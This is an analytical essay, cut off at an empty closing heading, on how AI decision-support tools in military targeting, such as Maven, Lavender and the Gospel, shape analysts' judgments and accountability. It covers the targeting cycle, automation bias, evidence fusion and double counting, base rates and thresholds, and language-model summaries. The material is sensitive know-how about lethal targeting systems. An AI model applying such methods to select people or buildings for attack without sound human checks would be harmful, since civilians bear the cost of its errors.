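# How AI decision-support tools in intelligence analysis shape analysts' judgments and accountability

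## What the tools do and where analysts stand in the chain of decision

AI decision-support tools in intelligence analysis are programs that process surveillance images, intercepted communications, written reports and other data, and give a human analyst an assessment or a recommendation. In military use, the recommendation is often a list of candidate targets, meaning people, vehicles or buildings that the software proposes for attack but nobody has yet approved. The US military uses one such platform, Maven, in all its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Israel's army has reportedly used systems called Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza. A person reads the list and other people decide what to do about it, so makers and users tend to describe the software as an aid that leaves the decision with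 the people who have always made it.

That description raises the questions of whether the tool changes what the analyst concludes and who is responsible if the conclusion is wrong. The second depends largely on the first. If an analyst would have picked out the same building without the software, the software has saved her time and the old rules about responsibility still apply. If she picked it because it was at the top of the software's list, the officer who later signs the approval may be relying on a judgment that no person made.

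### How a candidate becomes a target

An analyst's job is to turn reports into a judgment. For example, a satellite image might show trucks outside a building, an intercepted call might mention a delivery, and an informant might name the owner. Any of these reports may be outdated, mistaken or about a different building. The analyst decides how far to trust each one, whether they are connected and how confident to be in the conclusion, then passes that conclusion to someone who will act on it.

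Armed forces put such conclusions to use in a targeting cycle, the sequence in which they find, check, approve, attack and assess targets. There are six phases in both the US manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), and its alliance counterpart, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). A commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff then develop targets, and work out which weapons or other means would suit each one. The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces to it, units plan and carry out the attacks, and staff assess the results, which feed the next round. The phases often overlap. (The Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, as Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relates from internal documents seen by Bloomberg.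 The roles described here are those of the 2018 text.)

Most of the analyst's influence falls in the second phase. Under an official US job description, DoD Cyber Exchange's *Joint Targeting Analyst*, the analyst builds and maintains an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages holding the intelligence, planning and legal information about one candidate target. Senior analysts present candidates to the intelligence agencies for vetting and to the commander for approval. NATO requires a basic entry to include at least an identification, a location, a function, a statement of significance and a description. Function is usually the hardest to establish. Anybody with the right imagery can check a building's coordinates, but the analyst has to infer whether it is a command post or a block of flats, and everyone further along the chain works from that inference.

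Under NATO's procedure, the folder then goes to the intelligence staff for quality control, where they check the accuracy of the intelligence behind the candidate target. Operations staff next lead validation, which covers whether the candidate fits the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and international law, and whether the sources are credible. A board chaired by the commander or a delegate then decides, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. Candidates that pass move to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if attacks on them carry conditions. Protected places such as hospitals belong on a separate no-strike list.

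Targeting officers manage these lists, reconcile nominations from different parts of the force and put the approved candidates in order of priority. If the draft list holds more targets than the available forces can attack, US planners draw a cut line to mark the ones they will probably reach. People were making ranked lists with a cut-off by hand long before any software proposed one.

The lawyer's role is to advise. Military lawyers review the compiled intelligence throughout the planning of a US strike, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Because the intelligence has already been compiled, a lawyer who reads the folder sees an intercept as the analyst has understood it. NATO expects its legal advisers to ask for further intelligence when they need it. This is a real safeguard, but it works best when something in the folder looks doubtful.

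Under both US and NATO doctrine, the commander decides on targets and is responsible for those decisions. Under the US manual, vetting by the intelligence agencies is not meant to spread that responsibility. It is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that its purpose is to clarify the risk and uncertainty of a target, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". NATO also holds individuals at all levels responsible for obeying the law of armed conflict, and expects those who carry out an attack to rely on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. That leaves some room for argument about the responsibility of an analyst who passed on a wrong fact in good faith, and more room if the fact came from a machine.

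All this describes deliberate targeting, where there is time to plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour there but accept that staff may know less about such a target before they attack it. A tool that produces ready-made candidates is most useful under this time pressure, when analysts also have the least time to check its output. A Pentagon manual publicized in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) warns that careless target development can, in extreme cases, harm the United States and its allies strategically.

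### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a human an assessment or recommendation but does not carry out the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides what such a system can do into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move, for instance) and prescribing (recommending a course of action or nominating a target). One system may do any or all of these. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) warns that the word "support" assumes the software helps the human decide well, an assumption that still needs to be tested.

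*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, uses a hypothetical example to show how such a system could enter the chain of decision. Analysts ask it to find and prioritise targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts about troop movements, and returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target seems about to move, she asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the damage estimate. The officer, the commander and the military lawyer must then weigh the danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every choice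 in this example, but the same system supplies the candidate target, its rank, the weapon options and the estimate of civilian harm.

An autonomous weapon is different from a decision-support tool, at least on paper. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the distinction depends on who makes the judgment about the target. Both definitions come from Directive 3000.09, which the Trump administration has since updated,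 so they may have changed. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the update, arguing that it would put more civilians at risk, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Blanchard and Bruun say the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how their mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system has no effect until a human believes it and acts on it. Safety measures for the weapon therefore concentrate on limits set in advance and ways to switch it off, while the safety of a decision-support system depends almost entirely on whether its users can notice a bad output and disregard it.

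The distinction can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, whose operator decides whether to fire at a detected target in manual mode but not in "auto-fire" mode, so changing a setting moves the same hardware from one category to the other. The word "select" poses a subtler difficulty. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator who chooses a target from a list has selected it, even if software wrote the list and left out everything else. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive does not cover decision-support systems at all, and they blame the assumption that tools which only shape a decision leave human judgment intact.

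CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an early example of such aids: SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, which took in radar reports, built tracks of approaching aircraft and showed operators which defences were in range. Decision-support systems as such date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early ones relied on elaborate decision trees, to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge. A rule-based aid gives the same output for the same input every time. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which a sceptical user can check by redoing the calculation. With machine learning, developers stopped writing all the rules themselves and trained systems on large amounts of data. The software picks up patterns from the data,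 and the path from input to output may be hard for anyone to trace. Large language models can also draft briefings and answer questions in ordinary English. Most recently, developers have built software agents that carry out a series of tasks with little prompting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one for proposing targets.

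### Trusting the software too much, too little, or about right

To illustrate the terms researchers use for reliance on such tools, suppose that software has scanned twenty warehouses and flagged four as weapons stores. An analyst has drone footage of each warehouse and must review all twenty. Three of the flags are correct. The fourth warehouse holds grain, and the software flagged it because of heavy truck traffic at night, which was due to the harvest. The software also missed one weapons store among the other sixteen warehouses because its deliveries came by car.

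Automation bias means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. If the analyst sees sacks of grain in the footage but nominates the fourth warehouse anyway because the software flagged it, she makes what psychologists call an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she skips footage of the weapons store, where crates of rockets are in plain view, because the software did not flag it. Errors of omission are easier to overlook because they leave no folder or list entry for a later reviewer to question.

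Reliance on an automated system is a bias when people trust the system more than its accuracy justifies. Blanchard and Bruun borrow a looser definition of automation bias, which applies when people trust a system's output above their own critical thinking. That definition would count anyone who trusts a calculator over mental arithmetic as biased, even though trusting the machine is often sensible.

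The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's output even when it should be followed. Suppose the analyst spots the grain and correctly rejects that flag, but then stops trusting the software and throws out the other three flags as well. She loses three correct targets, though nothing in the footage counts against them.

An analyst with calibrated reliance follows the software when it is likely to be right and rejects it when it is likely to be wrong. To do that, she has to know something about how it fails. Suppose it raises four flags, three in an industrial district and one among wheat fields. It would help her to know that the software relies on truck traffic and does badly near farms at harvest. She could then accept the three industrial flags, reject the one among the wheat fields, and review the unflagged footage on the assumption that the software never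 detects cars. Knowing only that it is right three times in four would not help much, because she couldn't tell from that which flag is wrong.

The rate at which analysts accept a tool's recommendations does not by itself show how well they are judging them. Suppose a tool flags four warehouses as weapons stores, and one of them actually holds grain. A calibrated analyst accepts the three correct flags and rejects the grain store. A careless analyst who accepts the grain store and rejects one of the real weapons stores also accepts three flags out of four. Telling the two analysts apart requires knowing what the warehouses held, and in a war that information often arrives late or never. A high rate of agreement with a tool is also weak evidence of automation bias unless one knows how good the tool is.

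Blanchard and Bruun, like Rosen and Anderson-Samways, expect automation bias to be a serious problem in targeting. According to the memo, people check less when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and time is short. This mechanism is plausible, but neither pair set out to measure how often it operates or whom it affects.

### Why the evidence is partial

Secrecy limits every kind of evidence on the two questions. Philosophical and political argument needs the least data, but it starts from premises about how the software works, and Wood and colleagues admit that for classified systems this takes "educated guesswork". Experimenters know the right answer to every case they set, so they can tell bias from sound agreement. However, they mostly have to use mock-ups because they lack access to the real tools and data, and participants' mistakes don't kill anyone.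 Researchers can interview and survey people who do the job, but those people may discuss only some of their work and may not know how much a list has influenced them. Reports from Gaza and from US operations concern real strikes, but they rely on anonymous insiders and official statements, and outsiders can rarely check one against the other. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who reviewed the public record up to September 2024, found it hard to establish which technologies a given system contained or what part it had played in a particular use of force. Legal analysts can state a commander's duties without any access, but to apply them to a wrong strike they need to know who saw which recommendation and what that person did to check it. NATO requires its staff to keep formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them. Such records could settle many of these questions, but armed forces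 seldom publish them.

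## How separate sources become a ranked list of candidate targets

Armed forces keep the details of particular systems secret, but much has been published about the methods behind them. To produce a ranked list of candidate targets, software usually takes in data from many feeds, picks out objects and names, links records that seem to concern the same person or thing, combines the evidence into a score, drops whatever falls below a cut-off, then sorts and displays the rest. Every step involves a human choice, and commanders, engineers and staff make most of these choices before an analyst opens the list.

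### From raw feeds to records

Data fusion combines reports from different sources into one record of a person, object or place. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what a military system may take in: sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, orders, social media and data bought from companies. Somebody decides which of these to connect. A system with plentiful phone data but hardly any data on where displaced families are sheltering will show the phones in much more detail than the families.

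Some gaps come from how organisations store and share data. In the two planning processes that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined, individual units kept much of the necessary data in slides and spreadsheets. Ellison's primer for intelligence analysts, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), adds that agencies have long struggled to combine data at different levels of classification. Data can also be out of date. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, appears to have resulted from faulty historical data.

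Image-recognition software then turns pictures into records. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* explains that the software identifies a missile, for example, by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. (Arthur Holland Michel wrote the report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which added its own observations.) The labels limit which distinctions the software can draw, so if the people who labelled the images used "armed man" for both fighters and police officers, it can't distinguish between them. The ICRC raises this kind of problem when it warns about bias against people who carry weapons legitimately.

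A model's performance also depends on where its training images were taken. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in aerial images. If developers trained it on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators cannot always tell when performance has dropped.

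Labels for people are harder to get right than labels for missiles or tanks. In supervised learning, Ellison explains, developers pick a target variable whose values they already know for the training cases, and the software searches for the formula that best reproduces those values. Someone can check a tank's label against the photograph, but the "known" values for membership of an armed group may come from an earlier list of suspects. A model trained on that list finds people who resemble the earlier suspects and reproduces any mistakes in the list.

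The software also has to work out which records refer to the same person. Suppose an intercepted call comes from a phone registered to "M. Hassan", a land registry names "Mohamed Hasan" as the owner of a warehouse, and a camera films a truck that a man of that name sold last year. A strict matching rule that requires the same identity number would leave three thin records and perhaps miss a real connection. A loose rule that accepts similar names in one district might merge two or three different men into one. The merged record would look better supported than any of the originals, and an analyst who sees only that record has little reason to suspect that the warehouse owner never made the call.

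### Combining evidence, and counting it twice

The standard way for software to combine several pieces of evidence in a record is to use likelihood ratios. A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving that report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the hypothesis is false. In an invented example, informants correctly name 40% of weapons stores and wrongly name 4% of other buildings as weapons stores, so an informant's report has a likelihood ratio of 10.

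How likely the building is to be a weapons store after such a report depends on how likely it was before. Bayes' theorem gives the rule in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of source 1 × likelihood ratio of source 2

Suppose one building in a hundred in the area is a weapons store, so the prior odds for any given building are 1 to 99. An informant names one building, and this report has a likelihood ratio of 10, so the odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Then an intercepted call mentions weapons there, also with a likelihood ratio of 10, and the odds rise to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%.

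That second multiplication assumes that the two sources are independent, given the truth about the building. In particular, if the building is harmless, a false report from the informant must not make a false remark on the phone more likely. If the caller was only repeating the informant's story, the call adds no evidence and the probability is still about 9%. Software that multiplies by 10 again will show even odds for a building that is more than 90% likely to be harmless. Whether or not the sources are independent, the analyst sees an informant and an intercept that agree.

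Engineers call this mistake double counting. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), which deals with networks of sensors that pass estimates to one another, also uses the terms "rumor propagation" and "data incest." According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), data streams can depend on each other because they use the same map or prior estimate, or because one already contains measurements from the other. Similarly, in intelligence, two agencies may be running the same informant, or a database entry that seems to confirm a report may be last year's write-up of that same report.

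Dependence is often partial, but even weak dependence removes much of the apparent confirmation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the value of three agreeing reports from one source when each report alone is right 65% of the time. If the three err independently, they count as three reports and have a combined likelihood ratio of about 6.4. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.3, they count as about 1.7 independent reports, with a ratio of about 2.9. If they are copies, they count as one report, with a ratio of about 1.9.

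When engineers don't know how far two sources depend on each other, they can combine them using a cautious rule called covariance intersection. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates it with two estimates of the same quantity, each with a variance (a measure of how widely the errors spread) of 1. The ordinary formula for independent estimates gives a combined variance of 0.5. But if both estimates contain the same error, combining them adds no precision, and the variance should remain 1. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 1 whether or not the sources are independent. This avoids false confidence but discards information when the sources are independent. Counting only one source in the weapons-store example has the same drawback. If the sources were independent, the probability would stay at 9% when it should be 50%, and a real weapons store might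 never reach the list.

Two identical outputs may come from two photographs or from one photograph that the software processed twice. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, prove that no formula for combining outputs can distinguish these cases using only the outputs' numerical values. It also needs a record of where each output came from. For a target list, the system's designers have to make it keep each report's origin attached through every later step, and the people filing reports have to know the origin and enter it.

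### Scores, cut-offs and rare targets

After fusion, the system gives each candidate a score. Lavender, for example, reportedly scored people on data such as their phone contacts and changes of address. The ICRC gives the example of an output that rates a vehicle as an enemy tank with 85% confidence. If developers have checked the system's scores against cases where they know the answer, and found that the percentages match how often the system was right, an analyst can read this as meaning that about 85 of every 100 vehicles with that score are tanks. Without that check, an analyst might still read the score this way, but it may mean only that the vehicle looks a lot like the tanks in the training pictures.

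Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system shows a candidate or treats it as a target. The effect of that choice depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the records searched that really are what the system is meant to find.

Suppose, using invented figures, that software searches 100,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are weapons stores. At the chosen threshold, it flags 90% of the weapons stores (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the other buildings unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 900 weapons stores and 5% of the 99,000 other buildings, which is 4,950. Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is about 15%.

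A flag is 18 times as likely for a weapons store as for another building (90% divided by 5%), so its likelihood ratio is 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. The flag is strong evidence, but weapons stores are so rare that most flags are still wrong.

A seller could truthfully call this software 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 buildings correctly, but software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. If developers tested it on equal numbers of weapons stores and harmless buildings, about 95% of its flags would be correct, compared with 15% in the field, even though its sensitivity and specificity would be the same. An accuracy figure from a test therefore means little to an analyst unless she knows how common real targets were in the test and how common they are where she is searching.

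Narrowing the search can help more than improving the software. If other intelligence shows that all 1,000 weapons stores are among 10,000 buildings in one district, the same software flags 900 of the stores and 450 other buildings, so two thirds of its flags are correct. This assumes that its error rates stay the same in that district, but they may change if the district also has many warehouses that look like weapons stores.

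Raising the threshold also cuts false flags, but at the price of missing more real targets. The figures below are again invented.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Missed targets | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 95% | 900 | 4,950 | 100 | 15% |
| Middle | 70% | 99% | 700 | 990 | 300 | 41% |
| High | 40% | 99.9% | 400 | 99 | 600 | 80% |

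The best row depends on how bad each kind of error is, which no technical test can determine. If scores are true probabilities, and a commander considers a false positive nine times as bad as a missed target, she should accept only candidates above 90%. If she considers the two equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. So a threshold contains a judgment about how bad it is to hit the wrong building compared with leaving a real target alone, even if the engineer who set it only wanted to keep the list manageable.

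The right threshold also depends on what the list is for. A low threshold makes sense if a flag means only that someone should look at a building, since a false one wastes half an hour, but it is a terrible threshold for deciding what to bomb. This becomes a problem when staff draw up a list for the first purpose and other people use it for the second. Users may also set their own thresholds. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir, the US software company that makes Maven's platform, says its MetaConstellation product alerts operators when the data satisfy rules the operators have defined. An officer who writes such a rule is choosing a threshold, even if no one has told her its error rates.

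### Ranking and display

The system must then rank the remaining candidates, which it can do in more than one way. Suppose a supply depot is 90% likely to be a genuine target and a suspected headquarters is 50% likely to be one. Ranked by probability, the depot comes first. But if planners give the depot a military value of 2 and the headquarters a value of 5, multiplying value by probability gives 1.8 for the depot and 2.5 for the headquarters, so the headquarters comes first. Staff could also sort by how soon a target may move or by which weapons are nearby. An analyst who doesn't know how the list was sorted may take first place as a sign of certainty. A later section describes experiments on how people react to rankings.

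The display filters the list again. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, users can build their own dashboards, reports and control panels, and a system can tailor what it shows to each person's role. A corps-level artillery officer might see likely threats, their priority and the friendly units best placed to attack them. She then doesn't have to search through irrelevant material, but somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. On a map of flagged buildings, a building just below the threshold may look the same as one that nobody has examined. A clinic next door may appear only if the user switches on another layer.

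A shared display can also prevent mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe US air planners working from spreadsheets and slides that differ between commands. If new information moves a place from the target list to the no-strike list, planners with an old copy may still attack it. A single system that updates every list at once would remove that danger if everyone who needs it has access. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may cross-check less if they assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

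Finally, the display may combine several analyses in one recommendation. According to RUSI, Maven's platform hosts AI tools for tasks ranging from fusing intelligence to estimating collateral damage. The ICRC warns that when one output replaces steps that people used to carry out separately, the user may be left deciding only whether to trust the system. An error at one step can also carry through to the later ones. If a recommendation depends on five steps, each right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are unrelated, all five will be right only about 77% of the time. An analyst could catch some of those errors, but only if she can examine the steps separately.

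### How long a real check takes

Software can produce candidates much faster than people can examine them. As an illustration, suppose a system puts 1,000 candidates in an analyst's queue. Reviewing them all takes her 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, but 500 hours, or more than 62 eight-hour days, at 30 minutes each. In 20 seconds she can read a summary and glance at an image, but she can't listen to the original call, find out where the informant got his story, or look for signs that the building is now a school.

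The amount of this work depends largely on the threshold. At 30 minutes per flag, the low threshold in the table produces 5,850 flags and 2,925 hours of work, while the high threshold produces 499 flags and about 250 hours. A commander who wants a long list checked thoroughly therefore has to find more analysts, wait longer, or raise the threshold and accept more missed targets. Time saved elsewhere could go into checking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that staff planning ammunition supplies could use the hours that software saves either to react faster or to examine the plan and its alternatives.

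More time helps an analyst only if she has new evidence to examine. Suppose one of the 5,850 flagged buildings has a 15% chance of being a weapons store. If she finds an independent source with a likelihood ratio of 10, the chance rises to about 65%. If she instead finds an intercept in the record that seems to confirm the flag, but the software had already used that intercept to produce the score, the chance is still 15%. An analyst who doesn't know this can check the flag conscientiously and still count the same evidence twice.

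### What language models add

Language models let analysts query all this material in plain English and summarize it. Wood and colleagues describe an audio system from the company Primer. According to Primer's marketing, the system filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it into English and summarizes it in bullet points. A model that can do this can also draft the pages of a target folder, including the statement of what a building is used for.

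These tools are so flexible that it is hard to know which tasks anyone has tested them for. Probasco and colleagues describe product demonstrations in which a single assistant identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They worry that operators will use such a tool for tasks nobody has validated it for, especially since talking to it feels like talking to a colleague.

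Summaries can also separate a claim from its source. Suppose an informant says his cousin saw crates going into a warehouse last spring, and a man in an intercepted call says he has heard that "they keep things there". A model summarises these reports as "Multiple sources indicate that the warehouse is used to store weapons." The summary has turned crates and "things" into weapons, and last spring into the present. It leaves out that the informant saw nothing himself and that the caller may have been repeating the same rumour. A reader cannot recover any of this from the summary alone.

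*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) lists similar errors in AI search tools. A tool may present a regional fact as a general one, drop a condition stated in its sources, or add doubt to a well-supported fact. These errors can occur when the sources agree with each other, so an analyst wouldn't find them just by looking for contradictions.

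The summary may then go back into the system as a new document. If another model later reads both the summary and the informant's original report, it may treat them as two sources and again raise the probability of a weapons store from 9% towards 50%. Software that looks for duplicate text may not help, because a summary rewords the original. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a standard detector of this kind on news articles. The detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that language models had reworded.

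Whether repetition makes language models themselves more likely to accept a claim depends on the model and on the information it has about the sources. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets, while phi4, another fairly small model, accepted 21% and 90%. A note explaining that the copies all came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Without the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports and all of them after three reports in different words. It accepted none when given the note. These models are now old, and they had no other information about the people in the claims.

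The much newer models that Shao and colleagues tested did better. Each problem gave the models six reports from two sources, with exact figures for how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in nearly all of 2,976 problems. When the researchers described the dependence in words and withheld the figures, Claude Opus 5.5 came that close in only 319 of 998 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since the models no longer had the numbers needed for an exact answer. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave three copies from one source almost as much weight as three independent reports.

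So the best models can weigh dependent evidence correctly when they are told how strongly the reports are correlated, but intelligence files rarely include that information. Telling a model to count each source only once can also introduce errors. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction made the two strongest models less accurate when reports from the same source erred independently. People aren't naturally more reliable at this. They tend to treat related reports as separate evidence, a habit psychologists call correlation neglect.

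Designers can require the system to show its sources. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, calls for every recommendation to come with a justification that users can trace to the underlying data. This would let an analyst open the informant's report and see the word "cousin". She might still not learn that the intercept repeats the same story, because she would need to know where the caller got his information. Secrecy rules could also limit what she sees. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect systems to redact shared material according to its classification and the recipient's need to know. An agency that removes an informant's identity to protect him may also remove the only sign that two reports came from the same man.

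### What public documents leave out

Public sources describe the purpose of these systems much better than their inner workings. Probasco and colleagues, who reviewed a range of mostly American products, write that they lack exact information about how each one works. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. RUSI finds it unclear how much humans oversaw the AI tools that US forces used in Iran.

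The calculations above depend on details that are missing. To judge a real list, an outsider would need to know what the training labels meant, how the system matches names and phones, whether it keeps track of shared sources, who set the threshold and how long analysts spend on each candidate. An outsider could not work out how many flags are wrong from a published accuracy figure alone. The army would also have to say how common real targets are among the records it searches, and it may not know.

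## The claim that the tool is neutral, and the case against it

Human choices shape a target list, but the people who build and use the software usually call it a tool, an aid or a database. Those words suggest that the software is neutral, which could mean that it has no aims of its own, that its output is free of bias, or that it leaves the user's judgment unchanged.

The first claim can be true while the other two are false. A hiking map, for example, has no wishes about where anyone walks. But if the surveyors left out half the footpaths, hikers who rely on it will walk on roads more often. Even a complete map changes where people walk, because it shows them paths they didn't know about.

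### What each claim amounts to

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) holds that machines cannot "decide" or "choose" anything and only "execute processes". That seems right for software that scores warehouses as possible bombing targets, since it has no aims of its own, but it can still serve the aims of the people who made it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) points out that a system's design reflects its programmers' choices, which often involve values. For example, programmers may set a threshold based on the judgment that missing a target is worse than flagging one falsely.

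The claim that the output is free of bias has official backing in Washington. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth has defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). In a memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI. A critic quoted in the same piece asks what objectivity means when a system is "recommending targeting priorities". Hegseth was mainly objecting to what he calls ideological tuning, but a model with no political slant can still mistake a grain store for a weapons store. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used by Israel's army in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Better data would help with such errors, but whether a headquarters should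 rank above a supply depot depends partly on what the commander values, and no benchmark can show that the answer is true.

If the tool left analysts' judgment unchanged, it would be useless. Israel's army (IDF, 2024) says its tools make analysts' work "more informed and precise", so it expects their conclusions to change. A more sensible version of the neutrality claim is that the tool changes judgment only as far as the evidence warrants. In the earlier example of weapons stores, a flag justified raising the probability that a building held weapons from 1% to about 15%. An analyst who raises it to 60% because a computer flagged the building has gone well beyond the evidence.

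The tool also affects which buildings the analyst looks at. The IDF says its tools are meant to "focus the intelligence analyst on information that is likely to be relevant". If she examines fifty flagged buildings and has no time for the rest, every target she nominates will come from those fifty, even if she judges each one perfectly.

### The case for the neutral view

Defenders of these systems say that the tool sorts, people verify and commanders decide. During the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools help his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", but that "[h]umans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain", the process of identifying and striking targets, from AI that controls it. In Task &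 Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, he says that what matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

The IDF gives a more detailed account of the human checks. Its rules require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification. The Gospel suggests objects for the analyst to research. She must then examine the sources behind the suggestion for herself, and may not rely on the suggestion alone. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed fighters whom soldiers may attack. An operational commander, who is never the officer who identified the target, decides whether to strike. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* adds that the IDF uses these systems only in the early,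 intelligence-gathering phase, and that legal advisers and others check the results later. (A later section compares this account with what insiders have told reporters.)

Those who consider the tool neutral attribute failures to human rules, human thresholds or bad data. In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer expressing his own views, says AI was probably not the source of the failure in the strike on the school in Minab, Iran. He suspects outdated intelligence, and says that people validated the strike using satellite imagery. Palantir executive Louis Mosley called Maven "a support tool" in a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline. Asked whether commanders short of time might rubber-stamp its output, he said that was a question for the militaries that use it.

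Defenders can also argue that analysts see only part of the available information even without the software. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. The reports they happened to read would have shaped their conclusions too, and nobody chose those reports carefully. A tool might also bring up reasons not to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application that can search reports for signs of civilians at risk.

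This is a good case against the idea that machines have taken over targeting, but it mostly concerns who has the authority to decide. A rule against relying solely on a suggestion doesn't determine how much weight the analyst gives it. If people reviewed the Minab strike, Fecteau's own example, and still approved it, the human check failed. His account doesn't show whether reviewers would have made the same mistake with a paper map or looked less hard because software had already processed the intelligence. He does worry that AI recommendations may create "an aura of probabilistic certainty that encourages agreement instead of scrutiny".

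Several layers of review also help less if everyone reads the same material. Suppose an analyst, an intelligence officer and a lawyer each catch half of the wrong candidates they see. If their mistakes are independent, one wrong candidate in eight gets past all three. But if they all work from the same folder and make the same mistakes because of the same misleading records, half get past.

Researchers could test the neutral view by checking its predictions. Analysts who see the same evidence with and without a flag should reach conclusions that differ only as much as the flag's accuracy justifies. If an army secretly added bad candidates to a list during an exercise, analysts should reject more candidates. And if later checks correct the tool's slant, the approved targets should be less slanted than the software's list.

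### Whether an aid is harmless

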